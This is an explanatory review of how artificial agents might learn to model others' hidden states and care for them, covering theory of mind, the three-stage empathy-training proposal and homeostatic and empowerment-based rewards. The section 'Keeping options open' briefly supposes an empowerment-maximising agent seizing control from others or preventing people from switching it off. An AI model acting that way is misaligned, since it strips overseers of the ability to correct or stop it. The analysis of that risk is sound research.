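# Training agents to model other agents' hidden internal states

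## What is a hidden internal state, and what does modelling one involve?

A hidden internal state is a variable inside an agent that affects its behaviour and that other agents cannot observe. For example, a person, an animal or a robot may be low on energy, have a goal, or be mistaken about where things are. Modelling another agent's internal state means estimating that variable from visible evidence and using the estimate to predict what the agent will do. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists and philosophers, who studied how people do this before engineers tried to build it into machines.

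Suppose one agent watches another, its partner, walk past a pile of food without stopping. The partner may be full, may not have noticed the food, or may be on its way to something better. Each explanation fits what the observer saw but calls for a different response. A full partner needs nothing, one that missed the food would benefit from a signal, and one heading for better food is worth following.

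### Agents, policies and what they can observe

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026), a review of empathy in robots and virtual characters, describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions to act on it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A very simple policy might be to eat if food is within reach and energy is low, and otherwise to keep walking.

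A programmer can write such a rule by hand, or the agent can learn it. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and tries actions. It receives a number called the reward, which the designer sets to mark good and bad outcomes (say, +1 for eating when hungry and −1 for falling into a pit), but it is not told which action was correct. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward over the long run more likely.

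Learning of this kind gets harder under partial observability, where an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of the world. For example, card players cannot see each other's hands. Other agents' internal states are hidden even when their surroundings are in plain view. If a partner observes *o* and has internal state *z*, its policy gives each action *a* a probability π(*a* | *o*, *z*). The observer sees *a* and may have a fair idea of *o*, but has to infer *z*. That usually requires some idea of π as well, because the same action can indicate different states under different policies.

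This definition does not require consciousness. A battery reading inside a robot counts as an internal state if it affects what the robot does and other agents cannot read it. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and that people do not usually conclude from this that it has feelings.

### Kinds of internal state

Internal states differ in what they are about and in how long they last.

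| Kind | What it is | How it could explain walking past the food |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome the agent acts to bring about | The partner is heading for better food |
| Belief | What the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | The partner takes the pile to be stones |
| Bodily need | A gap between an internal variable, such as energy, and the level at which the agent functions | The partner has just eaten, so there is no gap |
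| Affect | A state such as pain or fear that changes how the agent acts | Something near the food frightens the partner |
| Disposition | A lasting tendency that differs between agents | The partner never eats this kind of food |

Goals and beliefs explain behaviour together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Someone who knows both facts can explain why Steve has left the house, predict where he is going and meet him there. Someone who knew only that he wants a banana would have as much reason to look for him in the kitchen.

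Lim and Yalçin start from homeostasis, the process of keeping internal variables close to the values at which an organism functions. A newborn cries when hunger or cold threatens this balance. For a robot, a low battery could be the equivalent of hunger and an overheated motor the equivalent of being too hot, since both threaten its ability to keep working.

An emotion is easy to confuse with its outward expression, which is only evidence of the emotion and sometimes poor evidence. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, argue that most computational work on emotion recognises and imitates faces, voices and gestures, and so treats an emotion as a mere label. A system that sorts photographs of faces into "sad" and "happy" may have learned to recognise expressions without learning much about the states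 that produce them.

Dispositions change slowly, so an observer can learn about them over many meetings. Hunger and fear can come and go within minutes, so last week's estimate of them is of little use.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Psychologists call the ability to attribute such states to others, and to predict behaviour from them, theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability, called it a "theory" because nobody can observe the states directly and because the system of inferences can be used to predict what others will do. Leslie (2000) regards the lack of direct observation as the fundamental problem of the field. Children have to learn about mental states somehow, and it is not obvious how they can even attend to something they cannot see, hear or feel.

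The best-known test of this ability is the story of Sally and Anne, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used in a 1985 study. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has followed the story where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket. A false-belief test like this one checks whether an observer predicts that someone will act on a belief the observer knows is wrong.

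The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of minds could answer correctly by luck, just by naming the marble's real location. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) explain in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that to answer correctly, the child must know that Sally did not see the marble move and therefore still believes it is in the basket. The child does not need to know how Sally feels, or to feel anything in particular.

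A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a child may lose track of a complicated story. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its original place, Anne then moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but it is not a thought. Children who pass with the photograph but fail with Sally probably have trouble reasoning about minds, while those who fail both may just find the story hard to follow.

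### Reading minds with a theory, or with one's own mind

According to theory-theory, a long-standing account, people infer internal states from behaviour using a body of mostly unspoken rules about how minds work. One rule would be that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. Another, which links perception to knowledge, is that a person with working eyesight who faces an object in good light will see it. Theory-theorists disagree about where the rules come from. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argue that children form and revise hypotheses much as scientists do, while others, including Leslie, think much of the theory is innate.

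The rival account is simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward independently in 1986 and which Alvin Goldman developed in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). On this view people don't need a store of rules, because they can use their own minds as the model. To guess an opponent's next move at chess, I imagine having her position and her aims, run my own decision-making on these pretend inputs, and attribute the resulting decision to her instead of acting on it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, both critics of the theory, compared the two methods with two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will fly. An engineer can work it out from aerodynamics or build a model and test it, though a person simulating another mind doesn't need to build a model because they already have one.

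Goldman divides the procedure into three stages. The observer simulates the state, identifies what kind of state it is by introspection, and then judges that the other person is in it. Gordon thinks the middle stage is unnecessary. To find out whether Tom believes something, the observer imagines being Tom and asks whether it is true. The answer from Tom's point of view is what Tom believes. This disagreement matters to engineers because an agent built on Goldman's account needs some way to read out its own internal states, which an agent built on Gordon's may not need.

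Simulation typically goes wrong when the simulator lets her own beliefs and wants affect the result. By default, she assumes that the other person is like her in every relevant respect, and departing from that assumption takes effort. A hungry observer who fails to do so will expect the partner in the opening example to be hungry too, and will conclude that it cannot have seen the food. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* applies this idea to false-belief tests. On the simulationist reading, young children fail because they put themselves in Sally's place without adjusting for what they know and she does not. Some versions of theory-theory can explain the same errors, so the errors do not show which account is right.

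Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that another person, unlike a bridge, is very much like me, so running the same process in myself gives the right result even if I don't know how the process works. I find this reply convincing for people, but it means that simulation depends on the simulator being like whatever it simulates.

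 A battery-powered robot that tries to simulate a hungry human may be closer to the case of the bridge.

Many theorists now combine the two accounts. Heal reserves simulation for reasoning. If you want sushi and believe that a certain restaurant delivers it, others can reason as you would and predict that you will phone the restaurant. To predict how a drug will affect you, they need facts about the drug. Her division would assign much of bodily need to theory. Emotions may be an exception. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded to both. Simulation theorists interpret this as automatic, mostly unconscious simulation. But shared activity does not by itself establish that the observer uses it to understand the other person, and critics have strongly made this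 objection to similar findings about actions.

### Three components of empathy

In everyday use, "empathy" covers several abilities that most researchers distinguish. Cognitive empathy is knowing or inferring another agent's state. Affective empathy is having one's own state changed by another agent's state. Concern for another agent's welfare is a motive to improve it. Schaich Borg and Read call this motivated empathy and note that other writers call it compassion or sympathy.

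The evidence for separating cognitive from affective empathy comes partly from medicine. Schaich Borg and Read report that some people have trouble understanding what others know or believe but respond appropriately to their emotions, and some show the reverse. Brain studies also find that the two kinds of empathy involve different networks.

Feeling can occur with very little understanding. In emotional contagion, one individual automatically takes on another's expression and mood, and need not know whose feeling it was. A rat that freezes when another rat freezes may be an example. Many definitions of empathy therefore require self-other distinction, which means the observer has to know that the feeling started with someone else. Feng and colleagues' design for artificial agents includes this distinction, an internal state of the agent's own, and a mechanism that links others' expressions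 to that state.

Concern does not follow automatically from either of the other components. A chess player takes her opponent's perspective in order to win, and someone who shares another person's distress may look away to relieve their own. A good score on the Sally-Anne test is therefore no evidence of how an agent will treat others. Concern can also rest on a mistake, as when someone tries to comfort a friend who is not sad.

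### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose the partner faces two closed boxes, one with an apple in it and the other with a pear, and opens the left one. It may want the apple and believe the apple is on the left, or want the pear and believe the pear is on the left. The action rules out the other two combinations of preference and belief but is consistent with both of these. If the partner then eats a pear from the box, it may have wanted a pear, or it may have expected an apple and settled for the pear.

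Further evidence can help if it separates the partner's belief from its preference. An observer who saw the partner watch an apple go into the left box knows what the partner believes, and can infer its preference from the box it opens. Alternatively, the observer can set both fruits out in the open and see which one the partner takes. The inference still assumes that the partner acts sensibly on what it wants and believes, since a partner that chose at random would open the left box half the time, whatever it wanted or believed. The same ambiguity arises when an algorithm tries to recover an agent's rewards from its actions.

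It also affects anyone who wants to know whether an agent models minds at all. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, four short films of a man trying to reach bananas that were, for example, too high up or outside his cage. After each film she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, where the man had to take heavy blocks out of a box before he could move it.

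Premack and Woodruff could rule out simple matching of objects, because every object appeared in every film. That left three explanations. Sarah might have completed a sequence of events familiar from her own life. She might have attributed to the man a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. Or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would have done, without any view about what he knew. Even a perfect score on the original films could not distinguish between the last two, so Premack and Woodruff proposed changing the actor. If Sarah was choosing for herself, it should make no difference who was in the film.

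To model another agent's hidden internal states, an artificial agent needs three abilities. It must keep itself intact, which gives it needs and internal states of its own. It must predict other agents' internal states from their behaviour. It must also map those states onto its own, so that it represents a partner's hunger as something like its own hunger. One proposal from neuroscience is to train these abilities in that order.

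## What is the three-stage training proposal?

*Preventing antisocial robots*, by Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, proposes training an artificial agent first to keep itself intact, then to predict other agents' internal states, and then to map those states onto its own. It is a viewpoint article, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2023, that argues for a plan and reports no experiment. Its ten authors include Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California (USC) known for his work on emotion, and his colleague Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist.

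Christov-Moore and colleagues object to how artificial empathy is usually built, with systems that estimate what a person feels, produce a sympathetic response, or do both. They write in their abstract that this leaves out affect and so promotes "sociopathic behaviors". They are comparing such systems to people who can tell what others feel and have learned the expected response, but feel little or no concern. A companion robot that detects sadness in a voice and replies with condolences would fit that description, no matter how accurate its detector is.

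### The three stages

In the first stage, the agent learns to maintain its integrity in an environment with obstacles and rewards. Integrity here means the ability to stay out of states from which the agent can no longer act. For example, a small wheeled robot might operate in a yard with a few chargers and some ditches, where a flat battery or a broken axle would end its activity. Over many attempts, it learns when a distant charger is worth the risk of the ditch on the way. The agent finishes the stage with needs, a policy for meeting them, and some experience of what damages it.

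The second stage introduces other agents. The learner predicts their actions and internal affect, and the training procedure penalises its errors. If a second robot in the yard slows down and leaves its usual route, the learner has to predict where that robot will go next and how low its battery is.

The partner's internal state is harder to check a prediction against than its next move, because only the move becomes visible a moment later. In a simulation, the trainer can read the partner's battery level from the program and compare it with the learner's estimate. With a human partner, the trainer would have to use facial expressions, heart rate or what the person reports, all of which are only evidence of the state.

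In the third stage, the agent maps its models of other agents onto itself while still maintaining its own integrity. Damasio told Margaret Crable, who wrote about the work for USC in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that an empathic AI has to plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". When the second robot's battery runs low, the first would now treat the shortage as its own and have a reason to lead the other robot to a charger.

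The requirement that the agent keep its own integrity limits how far it should go. A robot that gave away its last charge would rescue one partner and then be unable to help anyone else. A simple way to express the trade-off is with a drive, a number that measures how far an agent's internal variables are from their preferred values. If *D*₁ is the learner's own drive and *D*₂ is its estimate of the partner's, the learner could act to reduce

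*D*₁ + *w* · *D*₂

where *w* is the coupling weight. At *w* = 0 the partner's condition makes no difference to the learner, and at *w* = 1 it counts as much as the learner's own.

### The argument for it

The case for training agents this way rests on three premises.

1. Aversion to harming others rests on the experience of being harmed.
2. An agent that predicts others' states without sharing them has no reason to care about them.
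3. Fixed rules cannot foresee every case in which an agent might do harm.

If the third premise is true, a designer cannot make an agent safe by listing what it must not do, so the agent has to care about the harm itself. Caring requires the agent to share others' states (the second premise) and to be something that can be harmed (the first). Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI" is necessary to protect people, which is a strong claim because it rules out every other method.

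The first premise extends an empirical claim about people to machines. People might avoid hurting others because they know what being hurt is like, but they also grow up with parents who scold them and laws that punish them, and it is hard to separate these influences. Studying people born without the ability to feel pain would not solve this problem, because they have still experienced other harms, such as hunger, fear and loneliness. The experiment would be easier with machines, because a researcher could train two agents that differ only in whether they went through the first stage, and then compare how they treat a partner.

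Even if the premise is true of people, a machine's experience of harm may be too narrow. Most people have never broken a leg, but they have felt enough pain to have some idea what it would be like. The robot in the yard has experienced flat batteries and broken axles, and it is unclear how that would help it understand someone who has been humiliated or has lost a parent.

The second premise is partly conceptual, because a prediction describes what is or will be true and does not by itself favour any action. A forecast of rain gives people a reason to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Likewise, an accurate estimate of a partner's distress will not motivate an agent that has no preference about whether its partner is distressed.

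*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) describes a simple simulation in which agents helped a partner when their own internal state was coupled to the partner's, but not when they could only observe that state. This supports the premise that the ability to read another agent's state isn't enough to make an agent help, at least for agents that otherwise aim only to regulate their own bodies.

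The step from this premise to the conclusion is weaker. Sharing a partner's state is one way to give an agent a reason to help, but a designer could also reward the agent directly whenever its partner's condition improves. This amounts to deleting *D*₁ from the formula above, which leaves an agent that has no needs of its own and works entirely to reduce its partner's drive. Vulnerability is necessary only if *D*₁ contributes something that the direct reward does not. It might, for example, help the agent to estimate *D*₂, because an agent that has run low on energy may be better at recognising the signs in others. That is a claim about how well agents learn, which an experiment could test.

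The third premise is the least controversial. Kaplan told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things its designers did not anticipate will also be able to do unanticipated harm. Crable gives the example of a surgery-scheduling program that starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more over those who are most ill. A hospital could forbid this once someone had thought of it, but the program might then find another objectionable way to rank patients.

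Rules are one alternative to vulnerability. Another, which developers already use, is to train models on examples of good behaviour and on people's judgements of their answers, in the hope that the models will behave acceptably in situations nobody described. Crable reports discouraging results from Roshni Lulla, one of Kaplan's doctoral students, who found that chatbots took on antisocial personalities with only a little prompting, while strongly prosocial prompts left them "just kind of neutral". But Lulla was testing instructions to finished models, so her results are little evidence of what different training could achieve.

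An agent trained in three stages would also face unforeseen cases. Its concern for a partner depends on its estimate of the partner's state, which may be wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on. If the scheduling program did not recognise that a patient was in pain, sharing the patient's state would not help, because the program's estimate of that state would not include the pain.

### Why the order of the stages matters

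The first stage has to precede the third because the agent needs internal states of its own before it can map another agent's states onto them. A chess program can predict its opponent's moves extremely well, but it has no variable that plays the role hunger plays in a person. Adding one by hand, such as a number called "energy" that falls over time, would not be enough under the first premise, which is about the experience of being harmed. The agent must have acted, failed, suffered the consequences and learned to avoid them.

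The second stage has to come before the third because an agent that maps inaccurate models of others onto itself will respond to needs they do not have. For example, a robot with a low battery may assume that its fully charged partner also needs to recharge, and lead it away from its work. The second stage should correct this mistake by penalizing errors.

The reason for putting self-maintenance before prediction is less clear. Simulation theory would suggest that an agent might predict others better if it had first faced the same problems. But it could also learn to predict a partner from observation alone and acquire its own needs afterwards. Either order would prepare it for the third stage.

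Human development does not follow the proposed order exactly either. Newborns often cry when they hear other babies cry, so something like shared distress appears years before children can predict others' minds well enough to pass a false-belief test. Defenders of the proposal could reply that this is only contagion, since a newborn may not know whose distress it is, and that the third stage is meant to produce something more discriminating. But the example suggests that an agent could begin to share others' states early and learn to interpret them later.

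Because of this order, an agent that has completed only the first two stages is good at protecting itself and predicting others but has no reason to care about them. That agent is sociopathic by the proposal's own standard, so whether it would be safe to build an agent this way depends heavily on the third stage working.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a vulnerable machine comes from an earlier paper by Damasio and Kingson Man, also an author of the 2023 article. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin with the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A machine that plays Go aims to win because its programmers chose that goal. Living things have a more basic goal, staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis. Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent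 in an unpredictable world should have this kind of goal too. They regard feelings as the way some organisms represent how well their bodies are doing, and suggest that a self-regulating machine could have an equivalent.

Man and Damasio say existing robots lack feelings because they have nothing to worry about. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, which quotes their paper at length, humans keep a robot's wires connected and its temperature comfortable. Man and Damasio would instead build robots from soft materials with embedded sensors. A paper cut wouldn't matter to a metal robot, but a robot with a soft skin could detect it and start a repair before anything inside was damaged.

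The robot would also need to connect what happens inside it with what happens outside. For this, Man and Damasio proposed using deep learning, which trains networks of many layers to find patterns in data. Such networks can already link one sense with another, for example by learning which lip movements go with which sounds. Man and Damasio expected that the networks could link sights and sounds to internal conditions in the same way, so that a robot would learn to associate the sight of a sharp edge with damage to its skin.

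The 2019 paper also contains an early version of the argument about rules. Man and Damasio hoped that a robot concerned with its own survival would find solutions nobody had programmed, and that its "basic goals and values would be organically discovered". They knew this might alarm readers, but they thought such robots would not be dangerous as long as the robots could also know about the feelings of others. They suggested two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy".

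Here they treat empathy as a kind of knowledge, a view that Christov-Moore and colleagues later rejected. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they write that a robot with real feelings would behave ethically if its design included "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". This link is close to the third stage of the 2023 proposal. That proposal adds an order of training, with a separate stage for learning to predict. The claim about ethical behaviour may be optimistic, as Science News remarked. A robot could end shared distress by avoiding the person who is suffering instead of helping.

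Another source is the work of the Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada, who wanted robots to develop empathy much as children do. In cognitive developmental robotics, researchers build robots that acquire abilities gradually through their bodies and interactions with people. Asada extended this approach to emotion under the name "affective developmental robotics". *IKEA effect and empathy for robots* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025) describes the aim of his work as producing more genuine expressions of artificial empathy.

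Asada shared the interest in bodily harm. In February 2020 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science about an artificial "pain nervous system", which linked a robot's sense of touch to its facial movements. Mind Matters (2020) quotes a report that such a system might eventually allow a robot to empathise with a human companion's suffering, but the outlet itself objected that Affetto, Asada's humanoid robot, only mimics reactions. That objection is fair, since a robot can grimace when hit without any internal state behind the grimace. The first stage of the 2023 proposal is meant to supply that state by making damage change what the agent can do and tries to do.

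The comparison with sociopathy appeared in a 2022 preprint on "robotic sociopaths", a year before the *Science Robotics* article. In 2025, some of the same authors developed the account of vulnerability in reinforcement-learning terms in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*.

Damasio has also received a US patent on giving AI a sense of vulnerability, according to Crable. She describes a system that would treat certain internal variables as measures of its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good actions would restore it.

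That description doesn't explain how an undesired action would upset the balance. If the designers choose the undesired actions and program each one to lower the system's "health", they are writing rules again and will still miss unforeseen cases. In the yard, the robot needs no rule against falling into a ditch, because the fall breaks its axle. Harm to others could affect the robot just as directly, but only if the third stage had already made its own condition depend on its partner's.

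## How can an agent learn to keep itself intact?

To learn to avoid ditches and flat batteries, the robot in the yard needs a reward that reflects its own condition. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward equals the reduction in the agent's drive. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed this in 2011 to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies stable, and roboticists have since used it to train simulated animals from scratch.

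### Reward as a reduction in drive

Suppose an agent has one internal variable, its energy *s*, with a preferred value, or set point, of 0. A negative *s* means the agent is hungry, and a positive *s* means it has eaten too much. Its drive could be *D* = *s*², which is zero at the set point and rises more steeply the further the agent strays. The reward for each step is

*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where *D*ₜ is the drive before the step, *D*ₜ₊₁ is the drive after it, and β is a constant that sets the scale.

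*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation with β = 100, in which food raises an agent's energy by 0.1 and each step lowers it by 0.003. An agent that eats when its energy is −0.30 ends the step at −0.203. Its drive falls from 0.09 to about 0.041, and multiplying this drop by β gives a reward of about 4.9. The same meal gives a less hungry agent a smaller reward and an overfed agent a negative one.

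| Energy before the step | Energy after eating | Reward for eating | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.203 | +4.9 | −0.2 |
| −0.10 | −0.003 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| +0.10 | +0.197 | −2.9 | +0.1 |

A fixed reward of +1 for food would be the same in all three rows. An agent trained on it would eat whenever it could and keep its energy near the upper limit, because only eating is rewarded. In this simulation the agent dies and the episode ends if its energy rises above 1, so it would have to learn to stop eating just before that point. A designer could reward food only when the agent is hungry, but would then need similar rules for water, warmth and every conflict between them. The homeostatic reward doesn't need these rules because the value of a meal already depends on the state of the body.

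Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviation from the set point over time, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward that is *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Adding up all the discounted rewards gives

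Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ = β[*D*₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ₊₁]

The agent cannot change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by lowering its later drives. Without discounting, the drives in between would cancel out, and the total would be the difference between the first and the last. An agent that nearly starved and then recovered would then score as well as one that had never been hungry.

Most bodies have more than one need. Keramati and Gutkin's general drive is

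*D* = (|*x*₁|ⁿ + |*x*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

where each *x* is one variable's distance from its set point. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a single variable gives *s*² again, but two variables interact. If β is still 100, a drink that reduces thirst from 0.3 to 0.2 earns 5.0 when the agent is not hungry and only 0.9 when its hunger stands at 0.6. Experiments on animals show the same kind of competition: hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

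The shape of the drive also makes the agent cautious. At −0.30, ignoring the step penalty, a guaranteed meal of 0.1 earns 5, while a gamble with equal chances of a meal of 0.2 or nothing earns 4 on average. Both options provide the same amount of food on average, but the agent does better to avoid the gamble.

An agent can also learn to act before anything has gone wrong, which a simple thermostat cannot do. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with a homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced their total deviation from normal temperature afterwards.

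### Integrity, health and vulnerability

A low drive does not guarantee safety. The robot could have a full battery, and so no drive, while its front wheels hang over a ditch. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) defines the danger itself, starting from the terminal state, a state that an agent cannot leave whatever it does.

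| Term | Definition | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given its current sensors, actuators and policy | The robot can still reach a charger |
| Health | The likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some period | The chance that the robot will still be running in a week |
| Sensitivity | The ability of particular states to change the agent's sensors, actuators or policy directly | Mud blurs the robot's camera |
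| Vulnerability | The extent to which changes in sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely | The blurred camera makes a fall into the ditch more likely |

Drive is at best a stand-in for health. It works well if the designer has chosen variables whose deviations precede breakdown, but it misses dangers that don't affect those variables.

Most simulated agents have very little sensitivity in this sense. Experience changes their policy's parameters, but their cameras never blur and their motors never wear out. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to change this. A simulation can hide part of what the agent observes, add noise, or reduce the precision of a sensor as damage accumulates. It can weaken the motors with use, disable a joint, or tie the maximum force to the agent's remaining energy. It can also degrade the policy by adding random noise to its parameters when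 the agent is under stress or by removing some of its connections after an injury.

Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a condition in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to improve that state. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move and can only wait for a partner to feed it. If its energy falls below −1, the agent dies.

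*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) applies the idea to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The digits affect the network's learning rate, so how accurately it recognises them affects its ability to keep learning. This was meant to help the network cope with concept shift, a change in which label goes with which image.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that can adapt to drastic changes must also be vulnerable to damage, because the world has to be able to change it drastically, and some of those changes will be for the worse. A robot that can attach a new arm, for instance, has a joint where an arm can come off. The argument is plausible for bodies but less convincing for policies, because a designer can let a policy learn without letting the environment corrupt it.

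### Simulated animals that feed themselves

Early experiments used simple worlds. Yoshida (2018) trained agents on a single internal reward for survival. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some cases from images. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of turning drive into reward and found that the difference between successive drive values worked best.

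One possible reason for using the difference formula is that it removes an incentive to die. If an agent lost *D* points on every step, a badly injured agent could stop its losses by dying. Under the difference formula, an agent whose drive stays the same earns nothing, the same as a dead agent, so it gains nothing by dying.

In the most detailed of these experiments, the agent had to learn to use a body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal needed two nutrients, one from each colour of food. It received 27 numbers about its posture and joints, 40 about the distance to food in different directions, and two about its nutrients. Its policy set the force at each joint twenty times a second.

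Each nutrient fell by 0.00015 per step and rose by 0.1 with a meal, so a meal lasted about 33 seconds of simulated time. The animal died if either nutrient went beyond −1 or 1. It received no reward for walking, but it learned to walk because it could not reach food otherwise. With the simplest metabolism, it also chose food according to which nutrient it lacked. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) therefore describes movement as a side effect of controlling internal states. However, the reward also included small penalties for tilting the body and using force, so it did not depend only on homeostasis.

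The researchers then tested the trained animals in a field where every ball contained the same mixture, 20% to 80% of which was the red nutrient, so no amount of eating could satisfy both needs exactly. Biologists have found that real animals settle this conflict in different ways. Some get as close as they can to the ideal intake of both nutrients together, some accept a surplus of one equal to their shortage of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns by changing only the simulated metabolism. For example, they produced the equal surplus and shortage by letting an excess of one nutrient make up for a lack of the other.

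Changing the drive also changed the animals' priorities. When blue was weighted 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as heavily as red, the animals tolerated increasingly large errors in red. A designer can therefore predict something about an agent's long-run behaviour from its drive, even though the agent works out every movement for itself.

The results call for caution for two reasons. In training, blue balls had always relieved a shortage of blue, and some animals kept chasing them in the test even when the balls contained mostly red. The averages also covered only animals that survived the 8,000-step test, and the weighting experiment left out conditions in which too few animals survived. The published curves of how animals ate therefore reveal little about how often they stayed intact.

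Other work has changed how the network uses the body's signals. *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) used internal state to direct attention within the policy network, so the network can in effect run different policies when the agent is hungry and when it is hot. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite evidence that networks in which bodily state selects the policy outperform standard ones, by a wider margin in more complex environments.

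### Keeping options open

Homeostatic reward depends on a list of variables and set points. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, needs neither. It measures how much control an agent has over its future:

*E*(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *A* is the agent's next *k* actions and *S*′ is the resulting state. The mutual information, I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), is the number of bits of information about the resulting state gained by knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *k* actions.

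In a simple grid world, a robot can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five states in one step, for an empowerment of about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, for about 1.6 bits. At the bottom of a ditch it can reach only one, for 0 bits. Every terminal state has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids terminal states without a penalty for dying.

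The result depends heavily on the horizon *k*. A robot with a minute of charge left can reach as many places in the next ten seconds as a fully charged one, so ten-second empowerment would give it no reason to recharge. Longer horizons solve this but require the agent to predict the effects of a vast number of action sequences. Drive reduction avoids those predictions because the designer specifies in advance that low charge is bad.

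The two rewards also differ once an agent's needs are met. A homeostatic agent at its set point can gain only by staying there. An agent that maximises empowerment always has a use for more control, and might take it from other agents or prevent people from switching it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who favour empowerment over long horizons, reply that restricting others usually backfires, since agents that cooperate can reach more states than agents that fight. This may be true of agents that depend on one another, but an agent powerful enough to manage alone would have less reason to cooperate.

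Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a related idea, the maximum occupancy principle, in which an agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible, as measured by the path's entropy. This rewards the agent for using its options, whereas empowerment rewards it for having them, whether or not it uses them. A dead agent has only one possible path, with zero entropy, so the principle also leads agents to avoid death.

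According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, such agents head straight for food when their energy is low and wander in varied ways when it is not. In another simulation, an agent shared its world with a pet. When its representation of the world included the pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move more, though helping was not part of its objective. That result depends on the designer including the pet's movements in the path the agent is trying to vary.

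### Hostile agents as part of the environment

An opponent might move to where the robot is going, unlike a fixed hazard such as a ditch. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes EVAAA, a benchmark with this kind of danger. Its simulated agents face predators, obstacles, changing temperatures and nightfall while they regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage.

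An agent can learn to avoid a predator without modelling the predator's mind. If the predator always follows the same policy, the agent can treat its behaviour as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) goes further and treats other agents' behaviour, like the weather, as a random disturbance outside the agent's control. This works less well when the opponent also learns, because an opponent that trains against the agent will look for its weaknesses.

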